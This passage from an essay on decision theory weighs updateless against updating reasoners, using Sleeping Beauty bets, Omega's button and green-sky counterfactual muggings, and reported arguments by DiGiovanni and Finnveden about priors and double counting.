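to each person, which is negative for any C below 9. Now take an evidential reasoner who sees her red jacket and stays at 1/2, since somebody was going to wear one either way. If she counted all ten losses under Tails, she too would refuse below C = 9. But she may doubt that the others will decide exactly as she does, or care less about their money than about her own. With C = 4, someone who counts only her own money values the bet at 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2 and accepts, although beforehand it was worth −$0.25 to her. Had she updated, her credence in Tails would have been 10/11, and she would have refused.

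So declining to update gives an evidential reasoner the best plan only if her link to her copies and her concern for them are both complete. That is a fair objection to recommending not updating as a general repair for EDT. It doesn't apply to an agent who computes the ex ante value of her policy directly, since she sees that accepting at C = 4 is a losing plan whatever she thinks about the other nine.

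### Would anyone still be updating?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post imagined an agent who expects her future self to reason better than she does now, and so does not want to commit that self to a particular policy. She also fears that her future self will update, or care only about itself, in ways she would now regret. Her best option is to change herself so that she no longer updates or has values that refer to herself. If this situation is common, most agents at most moments will descend from someone who made this change. The commenter found it strange that this kind of updating would be correct if almost nobody did it.

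DiGiovanni accepts that an agent should become updateless, but relative to the prior she has at the time. Her credences keep whatever she learned before the change, including which agent she is. It is no surprise that she should act differently from her successors, because a predecessor bound them not to update and nobody bound her. This seems right as far as it goes, since the number of agents who are bound is no evidence about what an unbound agent should do.

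The commenter's next argument is harder to answer. Suppose someone resolves today to become updateless relative to her current prior once she has worked through the philosophy. When she has done so, she may think that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had heard of the idea, and that not having heard of it was a historical accident she can now correct. Nothing obvious stops her from adopting her fifteen-year-old self's prior instead. DiGiovanni replies that there is nothing to correct. He says a hypothetical predecessor, choosing among plans before knowing who she would be, would call it a mistake to use the later prior, but he does not share that perspective. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from childhood, asking whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have fixed their outlook for good.

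A third objection compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both and adds red twice does not get purple. On this account, SIA and EDT are two ways of allowing for Beauty's second waking, and she should use only one. DiGiovanni answers that SIA is a theory of belief and EDT a theory of choice, so they are not rival attempts at one task. He also rejects the critic's claim that the right odds are those that systematically win, because it does not specify what to average over. In the coupon case, averaging over experiments and averaging over Beauties give different winners.

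### When a choice affects who exists

The coupon leaves the number of copies fixed. Updatelessness can be more uncomfortable to defend when the agent's choice affects whether anybody is in her information state. Suppose Omega wakes her in the year 2100 and gives her a button that costs $1 to press. Omega tells her that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she would not. In any other case she would have woken without a button.

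Suppose the two histories are equally likely beforehand and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time. Among the worlds in which she holds the button, humanity flourished in 99% if her policy is to press and in only 1% if her policy is to refrain. An evidential reasoner who updates on holding the button, separately for each policy, will therefore pay the dollar because pressing seems to make it much more likely that humanity flourished. Under the original prior, humanity flourishes with probability 1/2 whichever policy she has. She also holds the button half the time under either policy, so a policy of pressing costs her 50 cents on average with no benefit.

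Pressing looks absurd, but the case is weaker as an argument against updating in general, because a causal reasoner who updates will also refrain. She expects to refrain, so she will be nearly certain that humanity has died out, and she will see that a dollar cannot bring it back. The absurdity can therefore be blamed on EDT rather than on updating.

In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026), Finnveden discusses "buy and copy", the policy of creating copies after a lottery win, with a reader. The reader says the policy is bad because EDT picks whatever act would be the best news, not because EDT is combined with updating, and that the example makes this silliness especially vivid. DiGiovanni accepts such results and points to XOR blackmail, in which a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck or the recipient will pay, but not both. Someone already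 holding the letter logically cannot both refuse and find that no disaster has struck, so he thinks she should pay. An agent who thinks about the problem before receiving the letter can commit to refusing.

One could defend updating as a fact about what an agent values, but few people have the preferences this requires. On this reading, she keeps the original prior but gives zero value to everything that happens in worlds where nobody is in her information state. As long as her choice does not affect which worlds those are, she chooses as if she had conditioned, because conditioning only divides every expected value by the same probability. In the button case, the probability of holding the button is 1/2 under both policies, so the division again makes no difference and she still presses. Although she cannot change whether humanity survives, she can change which of the two worlds contains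 somebody holding a button, and she does not care what happens in the other one.

Counting nonexistence as 0 creates another problem. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities ordinarily doesn't change her choices. But suppose that Omega creates her only if it predicts that she will press, and that a world containing her is worth −10. She refuses to press, because −10 is worse than 0. If we add 20 to the value of every world that contains her, such a world is worth 10 and she presses, even though her preferences among those worlds haven't changed.

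A less extreme agent might care somewhat about worlds in which she does not exist. Suppose Omega offers only $101 for a policy of paying $100. A fully updateless agent pays, because she gains 50 cents on average. An agent keeps her $100 if the weight she gives money in the other world is less than 100/101 of the weight she gives money in this one. If Omega offered the usual $10,000, she would pay unless that fraction were below 1/100.

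DiGiovanni defends updating differently. He says that forming a belief does not feel like deciding how much to care about different worlds. He ignores the world where the coin landed the other way because it doesn't exist.

### A prior that nobody has held

In most versions of counterfactual mugging, somebody could have committed to paying before the toss. Suppose instead that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Omega now asks for $100 because of what it would have done for people under a green sky. Every human being has always seen a blue sky. Everyone has therefore always had the information that makes paying a loss, so nobody ever had a motive to commit to it.

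An agent who pays only because an earlier self would have wanted her to has no reason to pay here. The updateless reply concerns the people who would have lived under the green sky. They do not exist, but Omega can predict how they would have reasoned, and what happens in the actual world may depend on that prediction. If each of them would have thought "I can see the sky, so I exist" and updated, then people who reason that way do worse on average across both worlds. We reason as they would have, so we cannot arrange for only the real people to update.

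The two sides can agree on every figure in the coupon and button cases and still disagree about whether an agent's choices should be guided by a prior she never held. If they should, Beauty should pay 2/3 on Monday, an agent should pay Omega under a blue sky, and someone who becomes updateless late in life should undo the reweighting first. If not, an agent's plans can only start from what she believes when she makes them, and 4/5 is the right price for a Beauty with SIA credences and EDT who made no plan on Sunday. DiGiovanni concedes that he cannot call someone wrong who takes ex ante optimality as a basic principle. He denies only that a Dutch book gives anyone else a reason to adopt it. He cites Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of time-slice rationality, on which a person's earlier and later selves need not be any more consistent with each other than two different people, who can each act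 reasonably and still leave both worse off.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni extends this doubt to most arguments of this kind. A Dutch book or money pump shows that a pattern of choices across several situations turns out badly, but not what was wrong with preferring one option to another in any of them. He proposes keeping one's existing beliefs and values and adding the commitments they already recommend, instead of looking for new beliefs.

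*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also relies less on the theory of choice, because it treats the updateless recommendations as something like cooperation with one's past self. This works for the original Beauty, who has a Sunday self to cooperate with, but the people from the incubator have no past self, although their payoffs are the same as hers. Armstrong holds that such a difference in history should not affect the price. A reader who agrees with him needs a justification for the original prior that doesn't depend on having a past self.

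### Finding the prior

Even if the original prior has that authority, an agent still has to know what it is. Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, thinks the errors that follow from updating are avoidable accounting mistakes. He thinks the obvious fix is to choose a prior and never change it, but he has no complete prior. After a minute's thought he can estimate how likely a claim is, and the estimates he would produce this way contradict one another. He has to reason to make them coherent, and an EDT agent who changes her probabilities after a proof can count her copies twice, just as she can after an observation.

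One reply is that an agent needs some beliefs before she can use EDT, and that these beliefs cannot cause double counting. She can double count a theorem only if her choice is linked to the choices of people who have not proved it. If those people can reason without the theorem, it isn't one of the beliefs that reasoning requires. Finnveden thinks this reply works only if all agents whose choices are linked share the same basic beliefs, and therefore the same prior, which he finds implausible.

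Another reader suggests acting on one's best guess about what an ideal agent would calculate from the ideal prior. Nobody knows how to form such a guess, but the reader points out that an agent who updates has the same problem, because she doesn't know what an ideal updating agent would believe either.

The exchange also returned to whether a person's own history matters. At age five, one participant had been unsure whether Austria and Australia were different countries, and he saw no reason to give any weight now to worlds in which they are the same. He would start instead from something like the Solomonoff prior, which weights each possible universe by how short a program can generate it, so his childhood opinions would not affect it. Finnveden agrees that history would not matter if all of a person's uncertainty were about observations. But settling on such a prior and working out what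 it implies takes many logical arguments, and each is an update of the kind that can lead to a sure loss.

The participant then tried to show that updating does little harm. Someone who has no idea whether iron has 26 or 27 protons need not care about worlds where it has 27, which may be impossible. Her choice is linked to the choices of everyone, anywhere, who has to bet on a question they know nothing about, so she should bet at sensible odds to get good news about all those bets. Finnveden allows that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying, because it relies on each such bet mattering little in a large universe. If an agent learned that one decision was important enough, and that enough others faced the same one, her theory could still imply that she should make an exception and count the copies twice.
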